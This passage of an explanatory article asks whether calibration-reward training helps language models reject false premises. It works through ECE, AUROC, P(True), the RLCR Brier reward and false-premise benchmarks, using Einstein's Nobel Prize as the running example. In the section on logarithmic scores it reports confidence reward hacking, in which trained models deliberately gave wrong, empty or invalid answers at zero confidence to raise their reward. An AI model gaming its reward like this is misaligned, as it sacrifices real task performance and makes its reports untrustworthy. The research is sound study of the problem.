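# Does training a language model to be calibrated about its own answers help it reject false claims?

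## What is the difference between confidence in an answer and judging a claim false?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It answers questions fluently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, and readers often cannot tell the difference. Researchers have therefore tried to make models give reliable estimates of how likely their answers are to be right. A model is calibrated when these estimates match how often it is right. For example, when it gives its answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them should be. One way to improve calibration is a calibration reward, a training signal that scores the model's confidence along with its answer.

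All of that concerns answers the model produced itself. Models also receive false claims from other sources, such as an assumption in a question, a remark by the user, or a line in a document. It would be useful if learning when to doubt its own answers also made a model better at rejecting these claims, but few studies have tested this directly. The two abilities are easy to confuse because people say "I doubt it" for both.

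### The Einstein example

Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize makes a good test case because the popular account of it is wrong. The citation in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Albert Einstein* entry names his work in theoretical physics and especially his discovery of the law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of a metal. It does not mention relativity. Pal (2021), in *The incredibly strange story of Einstein's Nobel prize*, thinks the omission was probably deliberate, since the committee's own reports on relativity were hostile. The committee found nobody suitable in 1921, so it held that year's prize over and gave it to Einstein in November 1922.

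When a model is asked "What did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for?", it has to choose among candidate answers, and a good response names the photoelectric effect. Own-answer confidence is the probability the model gives that the answer it has just produced is correct.

The question "In which year did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for relativity?" asks only for a year, but it treats the claim that he won the prize for relativity as already accepted. Linguists call such background content a presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) describes the usual test, which is whether the content is still assumed when the speaker puts the sentence inside a negation or another question. For example, "I don't know in which year Einstein received the Nobel Prize for relativity" still assumes that he won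 it for relativity. When the presupposition is false, the question has a false premise.

The model then has to judge both the year, which the user asked for, and whether there was any such prize. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) splits the work into three steps. A system first lists what the question presupposes, then checks each item, then explains the one that failed. A good response to the Einstein question would correct the user and still give the date, by saying that he won the 1921 prize, announced in 1922, for the photoelectric effect and not for relativity.

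A user may also assert the claim openly, as in "Einstein got the Nobel for relativity." Here the model doesn't have to extract the claim from a question, and with no question to answer, it has no answer of its own to be confident about until it starts to reply. It must judge whether the user's statement is true. A good response disagrees plainly and gives the correct fact. It might also explain why the mistake is natural, since Pal recounts that the early nominations for Einstein were all for relativity.

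The last version puts the claim in a document the model reads. Many systems search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. *CrAM* (2024) is about misinformation that enters this way, and its sample texts include a correction of the same error about Einstein. Suppose the user asks the plain question and one of the documents states that Einstein won for relativity. The model has to weigh the document against what it learned in training. It cannot simply ignore documents, because they are there to supply facts it lacks. A good response answers "the photoelectric effect" and mentions that the document is wrong. If the user had asked what the document claims, "relativity" would be correct, so the model must also keep track of which question it is answering.

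In these last three versions the false statement is a presented claim, one the model met in its input and did not write.

### Four responses to a false premise

If the model replies "1921" to the question about the year, it is accommodating the false premise, which means answering as if the premise were true. The term comes from the study of human conversation, where accommodation is mostly harmless and useful. If someone mentions taking their dog to the vet, the hearer assumes they have a dog and moves on. The hearer would be less ready to accept a penguin, an example from Sieker and colleagues. When the premise is false, accommodation leaves the user's error uncorrected. The error is also easy to miss in the Einstein case, because "1921" is a fair answer to the neighbouring question about the photoelectric effect, so a grader who compared only the year would mark the reply correct.

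The model could also abstain by replying "I don't know", which is the best reply to some questions. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) lists several reasons a question may lack a good answer: nobody has discovered the answer yet, people disagree about it, the question omits necessary information, or it contains a false assumption. An example of the last kind asks how old the tortoise Jonathan was when he died in 2022, although he was still alive. Abstention suits a question whose answer is undiscovered. It does little for someone who believes that Jonathan died or that there was a relativity prize, because "I don't know the year" does not correct the belief and may even strengthen it.

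Premise correction means saying that the premise is false and what is true instead. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) takes this standard from the computer scientist Jerrold Kaplan, who argued in 1978 that the adequate answer to a question with a false premise is to deny the premise. Older work on question answering classed these questions as unanswerable, but Yu and colleagues argue that one can answer them by correcting the premise. In one of their examples, a user asks how anything ever moves if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, since the two ought to balance out. The mistake is the unstated assumption that both forces act on the same object, and a reply that misses it doesn't give the user what they need. Because such assumptions are unstated, annotators can disagree over whether a question contains one. When Kim and colleagues asked users to compare replies, they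 preferred explanations of the failed presupposition to the best replies that existing systems were designed to give.

The fourth response, a false challenge, is the opposite error of disputing a true premise. For example, "In which year did Einstein give his Nobel lecture on relativity?" resembles the false-premise question, and a model that had learned to object whenever Einstein, Nobel and relativity occur together would object here too. But Einstein did give his Nobel lecture on relativity, in Göteborg in July 1923. Any test that contains only false premises will miss this error, since a model that disputed everything would get full marks. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) therefore score replies on two matching scales in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. On questions with false premises, the lowest mark for an intelligible reply goes to one that ignores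 or reinforces the falsehood, and on questions with true premises, it goes to one that wrongly tries to correct the user.

Real replies do not always fit one of the four. Sieker and colleagues needed a category for imprecise answers, which do not show whether the model accepted the premise. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second model to sort replies into answers and two kinds of abstention: claims that the question lacks the information needed to answer it, and other refusals to answer. That scheme has no separate label for premise corrections.

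The most important mixed reply is "Probably 1921, but I'm only 40% sure." The model expresses doubt but still accommodates the premise. Its doubt may be only about the year, and 40% might even be a sensible level of confidence in that year, since the 1921 prize was held over until 1922. A user who reads this reply would not learn that there was no relativity prize.

### Calibration, expected calibration error and AUROC

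*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three expressions of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the pieces of text in its answer, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The three can indicate different levels of confidence. Below, "own-answer confidence" refers to the first two.

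Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A single answer given with 0.7 confidence is right or wrong, and neither outcome shows the 0.7 to have been a mistake. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

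ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose three models give the same answers to the same 100 questions and differ only in the confidence they state. Each model correctly answers 45 of the 50 easy questions and 25 of the 50 hard ones, for a total of 70.

| Model | Confidence on easy questions (45 of 50 right) | Confidence on hard questions (25 of 50 right) | ECE | AUROC |
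|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.245 | 0.74 |
| Same figure every time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

The overconfident model's gap is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.40 on the hard ones. Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.045 + 0.20 = 0.245. The third model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help tell good answers from bad because it is always the model's average accuracy. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put an equal number of answers in each, so ECE values from different papers are not always comparable.

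The last column, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the order of the scores matters, so the overconfident model does as well as the calibrated one. Its scores are too high, but they are still higher for its easy questions than for its hard ones.

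AUROC can compare any two classes. The table compares correct answers with wrong ones, whereas a test for detecting false premises compares questions with sound premises to questions with false ones. Suppose the calibrated model gets 20 more questions, all with false premises, and answers half with 0.90 confidence and half with 0.50, the same proportions as before. Its confidence then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting false premises, even though its calibration on the original 100 questions is still perfect. The numbers are invented and aren't evidence of how real models behave, but they show that good calibration on questions with sound premises does not by itself imply any ability to detect false premises.

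Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, makes the same distinction using three groups of questions: those the model answers correctly, those it could properly attempt but gets wrong, and those it should not answer as asked. Confidence might separate the first group from the second but not the second from the third.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Two measures from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) recur throughout work on this subject. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. To measure it, the researchers show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability the model puts on "(A)".

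P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before answering a question, that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict it by sampling 30 answers to each question and counting how many were correct. If 20 were correct, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which pulls the prediction towards two thirds. They describe P(IK) as a question about the model, while P(True) is about the world, even when the model is judging its own answer.

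P(True) therefore connects the two abilities, because its definition doesn't require the model to have written the proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues first applied it to options from existing multiple-choice tests, and only later to the models' own samples. They also note that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's. Chat systems, however, label who wrote each turn, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses these labels to present the same answer to a model both as its own and as the user's.

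One can ask a model for P(True) of the proposed answer "relativity" to the question "What did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for?" A value near zero is a judgement that the claim is false, but a value near one half is only uncertainty and would not justify telling the user that they are wrong.

P(IK) is harder to interpret when a question has a false premise, because its meaning depends on which answers count as correct. Take the question "In which year did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for relativity?" If the answer key lists "1921", a high P(IK) is accurate but useless for detecting the false premise. If only correcting the premise counts, P(IK) is the predicted probability that the model will do so. Wagner therefore treats P(IK), P(True) and a direct request to check the premise as three separate questions to put to a model.

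Training one ability could plausibly help the other. If a model assigns a 95% probability to Einstein having won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect, it should assign at most 5% to relativity, provided its probabilities are consistent and the two reasons exclude each other. The model already has the knowledge it needs to correct a user who says the prize was for relativity, and training that made its confidence more accurate might have made this knowledge easier to use in general.

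But the model has to apply that knowledge to a claim the user didn't ask about, and say that the claim is false. If a question asks for a year and assumes something false about relativity, the model can give a year, and perhaps a probability, without addressing the assumption. Low confidence in an answer is a different output from a judgement that a claim is false. Does training a model to express low confidence in its answers also teach it to judge claims false?

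## How do calibration rewards work, and what have they been shown to improve?

Calibration rewards are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the questions have known answers, the simplest score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training with this score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it also encourages them to guess.

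### Guessing under a right-or-wrong reward

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being correct. Under RLVR, that answer earns an average reward of p, while "I don't know" earns 0 because it doesn't match the answer key. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being correct therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance, so training reinforces the guess. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting model to a good test-taker, who guesses to get the highest score.

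RLVR also leaves confidence out of the score. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets no extra penalty when the model claims to be certain of it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, taken from a test of obscure facts. When asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, their RLVR-trained model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud.

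### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues propose scoring the confidence as well. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

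| Stated confidence q | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 | 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 |

Stating 0.9 instead of 0.2 gains 0.63 if the answer is right and loses 0.77 if it is wrong. If these were the only two options, 0.9 would be the better choice whenever p was above 0.55. When the model can state any figure, the best one is p itself. The average reward is

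p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it disappears when q = p, so the highest average reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.25, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.04. The model doesn't have access to p. It writes 32 responses to each training question, the program scores them, and over thousands of questions the responses whose confidence fits the outcome get higher rewards.

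RLCR still rewards guessing, though only slightly. A guess with a 2% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.0004 if the model states a confidence of 0.02, while an answer that is certain to be wrong receives 0 at best. "I don't know" counts as wrong, so it never receives a higher average reward than a guess with accurately stated confidence. For a question with a false premise, the reward depends largely on what the answer key counts as correct. The RLCR and RLVR models both answered the Jerlov Award question incorrectly, but the RLCR model expressed doubt about its answer, "Dr. David W. Schiedek". It remarked that the name is not well known in oceanography and gave a confidence of 0.25.

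### The problem with a logarithmic score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. So is the logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It looks like an equally good addition to the correctness reward, but its penalties have no limit. A wrong answer costs 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. If the model states q = p, the average reward is

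p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance p that the answer is right | 0 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness with Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

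*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this confidence reward hacking and proves that deliberate errors can increase a model's reward if, at near-zero confidence, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one. RLCR just passes this test, because the two rewards are equal. The logarithmic version fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence nears zero. Doubling the weight of the Brier score would also fail the test, because a right answer at zero confidence would get 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one would get 0.

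Removing the correctness reward altogether is worse still. Damani and colleagues took a model trained with RLVR and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

They also tested the logarithmic version on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never a valid option, with zero confidence. After training with the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. After training with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 nearly every time, so it predicted nothing and again scored perfectly on calibration.

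It is less clear how often this happens with real questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the logarithmic version on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and it showed no sign of giving up on answers. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They suspect the problem depends on the data and the size of the model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, which uses HotpotQA and mathematics problems, reports that models exploit such rewards on practical datasets, but selectively. Rewards that meet the paper's condition resisted the problem.

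The same paper shows that even sound rewards can push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Under RLCR, the penalty for misstating confidence is (p − q)², so overstating it by 0.2 is penalized as much as understating it by 0.2. Other rewards penalize one of these errors more than the other, and models trained with them tend, as expected, towards the error that is penalized less. A developer could choose such a reward to make a model less confident, but lower confidence overall wouldn't by itself help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

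### What RLCR improved

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs that are mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, but kept eight paragraphs with every question. The correct answers stayed the same, so the model could still be right by remembering or inferring the missing facts.

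One such question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which the answer key gives as "Lithuanian-born French". The remaining paragraphs only list his films. The RLCR model wrote that many of the films were French or Italian and answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The RLVR model answered "American".

On HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, the ECE was 0.37 after RLVR and 0.03 after RLCR. The RLVR figure was 0.37 because the model was right 63% of the time but nearly always claimed to be almost certain. On questions with paragraphs removed, the ECE was 0.54 after RLVR and 0.08 after RLCR. RLCR was nearly as accurate as RLVR on the complete questions, with 62.1% correct against 63.0%.

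Damani and colleagues then tested the same models on six sets of questions they had not used in training. The RLVR model's AUROC was 0.50 on all six, no better than chance.

| Test set | Content | ECE before training | ECE after RLVR | ECE after RLCR | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
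| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | expert-level science | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The average calibration error after RLCR is less than half that of the RLVR model and about half that of the original model. On CommonsenseQA, however, RLCR made calibration much worse. The model got 91% of those questions right, so its calibration error of 0.30 must come mostly from underconfidence. The RLVR model did better there only because its stated confidence is 85% to 100% on every kind of question, which happened to roughly match its accuracy on this one.

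This case also shows why the averages need some care, since a model that learned to state lower confidence on every question would reduce its ECE on any test where it is often wrong. The AUROC results are better evidence of a real gain because they depend only on how the model's confidence ranks its answers. AUROC improved on all six sets, though on expert-level science it was still barely better than chance.

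None of the six is a false-premise benchmark. Their questions have accepted answers, and a response gets credit for matching them. Even the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs have true answers, though the model lacks the text that contains them. These results therefore show that doubt about the model's own answers carries over from one subject to another, but they do not test whether it carries over to claims made by someone else.

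RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which tells the model to analyse its uncertainty, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt lowered its average error on the six sets only from 0.46 to 0.39, while the RLCR model reached 0.26 without the analysis. The researchers also trained a second model to judge the RLVR model's answers. Its average error of 0.24 was nearly as low as RLCR's, but its AUROC was only 0.58. The researchers suggest that RLCR transfers better partly because one model produces both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on whatever the model used to find the answer.

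Damani and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent, as they must be if confidence in the answer "the photoelectric effect" is to imply doubt about the answer "relativity". When only one answer can be right, the confidences in competing answers should add up to no more than 1. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 1. On other datasets they exceeded 1, although by less than the RLVR model's did, and the RLCR model could still give high confidence to contradictory answers. In such cases, a model may be confident in the right answer without doubting a wrong one, even when it wrote both.

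### Rewarding Doubt and fixed answers

The logarithmic score is safe to use if the model cannot change its answer to suit the score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) splits each response into two steps to ensure this. The model first writes an answer, which then stays fixed. It then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward applies only to this number.

The reward is ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong, with q rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and no separate reward for correctness. In the combined version above, a surely wrong answer could earn more than a doubtful one because the two had different values of p. Here the answer already exists when scoring begins, so p is fixed and the model can earn more only by stating a q closer to p. The researchers also cap the penalty by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, since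 the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Changing how a model states confidence could still affect its answers indirectly, because the same network produces both. But the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, another small open model, stayed at 63.1% on TriviaQA, its training set. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score alone to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, but when they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0%.

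On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. They then tested the model on two datasets it had not been trained on. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE did not improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after), but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

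They also compared their method with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is correct. The probe was slightly better calibrated than the trained model on TriviaQA but much worse on both new sets. So low calibration error on the training subject did not reliably predict how well a method would transfer.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues say their results suggest "the emergence of general confidence awareness". The benefits of training on trivia carried over to medicine and everyday reasoning, and a model trained on single answers gave better confidence figures when it had to list several. In all these tests, the model judged an answer it had just written.

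### Averaging over risk thresholds

Wu and colleagues start from the decision whether to answer. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the model is at least 80% sure. A scoring rule can reflect this by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −4 for a wrong answer. At an 80% chance of being right, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining, and above 80% it scores more. For any threshold t, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t).

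They first wrote the threshold into the prompt and varied it during training, but the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then asked the model to state a confidence q with its answer and used a simple rule outside the model to replace the answer with "I don't know" if q was below the threshold t.

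To reward the stated confidence q, they average the score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. They first rescale the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the same break-even point. The answer's score applies at every threshold up to q, and the abstention score applies above that. The average is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

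These equal the RLCR rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². The RLCR reward is therefore the score of a model that serves users with every level of tolerance for error, all weighted equally. Giving more weight to the most and least tolerant users produces a reward closer to the logarithmic score.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and then tested it on the factual questions in SimpleQA. Only 6.2% of its answers were correct before training and 5.8% after. Its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that calibration is a "transferable 'meta-skill'" that does not depend on factual knowledge.

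The rise in AUROC partly supports that conclusion, since the training contained no trivia. But the model was still far too confident. Its calibration error of 0.46 implies an average stated confidence of about 50%, while its accuracy was only 5.8%. Wu and colleagues describe this error as similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, two much larger models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was indeed close, at 0.45, but Grok 4's was clearly lower at 0.31, and GPT-5's was 0.10. SimpleQA was also the study's only test outside mathematics.

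Another method in the same paper transferred less well. Some kinds of reinforcement learning use a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this prediction can serve as a confidence score. On difficult mathematics problems, the critic had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the model trained to state its confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic did worse, with an error of 0.67 compared with 0.46 for stated confidence.

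In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the model to give a separate confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. They had no labels for the steps, so they used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the final answer and applied the usual reward to that. This encouraged the model to give its lowest confidence to the step most likely to contain a mistake. The AUROC for separating correct steps from incorrect ones rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having a model judge individual statements, although the model is still judging statements it wrote itself.

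### The narrow starting range of confidence

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, argue that this limits what calibration rewards can achieve. Before any calibration training, they sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high even when the answers were wrong.

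Suppose a model should state a confidence of 0.3 in an answer but nearly always states 0.95. Stating 0.3 would earn a higher reward, but the model rarely does so in the scored attempts, so training has little chance to reinforce it. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from any confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If the model states one level in 99% of responses, the total push on all levels is at most 2% of the gap between the best and worst rewards.

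Their experiment with RLCR on Qwen3-8B fits this account. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model moved between a few favoured confidence scores until its average confidence was closer to its average accuracy, but it did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

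Damani and colleagues had more success with the same model. RLCR raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA, and from 0.59 to 0.71 on average across the six other datasets. However, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the older Qwen2.5-7B, which used the full range of confidence scores after training. The benefit of a calibration reward therefore seems to depend on the starting model and the training questions as well as the formula. This matters for whether the training transfers to false claims, because a model that has only adjusted its average confidence has not learned which answers to doubt.

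Wang and colleagues address the problem by adding a training stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and its own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trains on an equal number of responses for each target, so that it learns to use the whole range of confidence levels.

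In this stage, the model learns both the reasoning and the confidence from correct responses, but only the confidence from wrong ones, so that it does not learn to imitate its own mistakes. Adding CalibSFT before five forms of reinforcement learning lowered calibration error and improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones across 16 tests of mathematics and general reasoning, while accuracy stayed about the same. The model learns to assign low confidence to faulty solutions it is shown, but every faulty solution in the training data came from the model itself.

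## What does a calibration reward ask for when a question rests on a falsehood?

The RLCR formula has no term for the truth of a question's premise. It can affect how a model handles false premises only through 1[correct], the grader's decision to accept or reject an answer. We can therefore work out from the formula which replies to a false-premise question would earn the most reward. This theoretical argument shows what training would favour if it worked perfectly, but real models may behave differently.

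### Four ways to grade the Einstein question

The question "In which year did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for relativity?" rests on a false premise. A model could accept the premise by replying "1921", or correct it by replying "He never won it for relativity. His 1921 prize was for the photoelectric effect." Each reply comes with a confidence q. The table shows the highest reward each reply can earn if the model can predict with certainty how the grader will mark it.

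| Case | Best reward for "1921" | Best reward for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training contains no such question | no reward either way | no reward either way |
| 2. The grader rejects every answer | 0, at q = 0 | 0, at q = 0 |
| 3. The grader accepts only "1921" | 1, at q = 1 | 0, at q = 0 |
| 4. The grader accepts only the correction | 0, at q = 0 | 1, at q = 1 |

Case 1 is probably the most common. Training maximizes the average reward over a particular set of questions, so two models that behave identically on that set earn the same reward, even if only one would correct a false premise elsewhere. Yu and colleagues point out that most question-answering datasets assume every question has a well-defined answer. They found false premises in 25% of the questions from a Reddit forum, but in fewer than 5% of those in Natural Questions, a widely used dataset, probably because its makers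 filtered the questions heavily. The theory in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also assumes that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

Such training might even discourage corrections. The question about Jacques Sernas describes him as an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*, which is true, but none of the eight paragraphs supplied with it mentions that film. A reply that disputed his role would be marked wrong and score at most 0. A guess at his nationality with a 40% chance of being right would score 0.16 on average if the model stated 40% confidence. When every premise in the training set is true, disputing one is always a mistake, so the model is never rewarded for it.

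In case 2, the training set includes false-premise questions, but no reply to them can match the answer key. Every reply given with confidence q therefore earns −q², whether the text is "1921", "I don't know", the correction or blank. The best possible reward is 0, at zero confidence. A true correction stated with 0.9 confidence earns −0.81.

That penalty could discourage corrections, because it depends only on the stated confidence but training adjusts the whole response. Damani and colleagues use a method that compares several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one response gives the correction with 0.9 confidence and another gives "1921" with 0.4. Their rewards are −0.81 and −0.16, so if these are the only two, training makes "1921" more likely.

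In Case 3, the answer key is "1921", perhaps because the person who wrote the question shared the misconception. The model then earns the highest reward by going along with the premise with full confidence. The correction contains the right year, but it is still marked wrong if the grader requires an exact match, as Damani and colleagues' grader does for HotpotQA. They also instruct the model not to put sentences in the answer field for that dataset. Mentioning the mistake in its analysis would neither raise nor lower the model's reward.

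An unreliable grader can also turn case 2 into case 3. Damani and colleagues use a second language model as the judge for several other datasets, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that such judges occasionally mark bluffs as correct. If a judge accepts "1921" half the time and never accepts the correction, answering "1921" with the best confidence, 0.5, earns an average reward of 0.25, while the correction still earns at most 0.

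The reward favours the reply the user needs only in case 4. There the grader follows Kaplan's standard, on which the adequate answer denies the premise, so a confident correction earns 1. A perfectly trained model therefore rejects a false premise with q near 1 in case 4, whereas in case 2 it marks one with q = 0. Anyone who used low confidence as a warning sign of false premises would miss the model's best corrections in case 4. A similar choice arises when a question lacks necessary information. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* leaves open whether a model should then say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with almost no confidence and point out what is missing.

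Case 4 favours the correction because of the grader, since RLVR with the same grader would also give the correction a reward of 1 and "1921" a reward of 0. An answer with probability p of being marked correct gets an average reward of p under RLVR and, at the best confidence, p² under RLCR. Both are highest for the answer with the highest p, so adding the Brier score changes the best confidence but not the best answer. If calibration rewards make a model correct more false premises than RLVR does, the improvement must therefore come from how training generalizes or from the path training takes.

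### One number for two kinds of doubt

Even a perfectly accurate confidence can be ambiguous. Suppose no answer counts as correct when the premise is false, as in case 2. The model's answer can then be correct only if the premise is true and the answer is right given that premise:

confidence = P(premise true) × P(answer correct, given a true premise)

Suppose two models have not yet learned how the grader treats this question. Model A is 90% sure that Einstein won a prize for relativity but, if he did, has only a 10% chance of naming the right year, so its confidence should be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Model B is only 10% sure that the prize existed but is 90% sure of the year if it did, so its confidence should also be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

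Model A lacks the date and should look it up, while model B has low confidence in the premise and should tell the user so. If both write "1921, 9% confident", the user can't tell whether the uncertainty is about the date or the premise. Both models also have the same expected reward, 0.0081, and neither can raise it by explaining why its confidence is low.

Wagner uses the same division to decide when a model should answer. The model needs one score for whether the question is answerable and another for whether its answer is correct, and replies only if both are high enough. A single confidence threshold would treat A and B alike.

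If the grader sometimes accepts an answer despite a false premise, the formula needs a second term:

confidence = P(premise true) × P(accepted, given a true premise) + P(premise false) × P(accepted, given a false premise)

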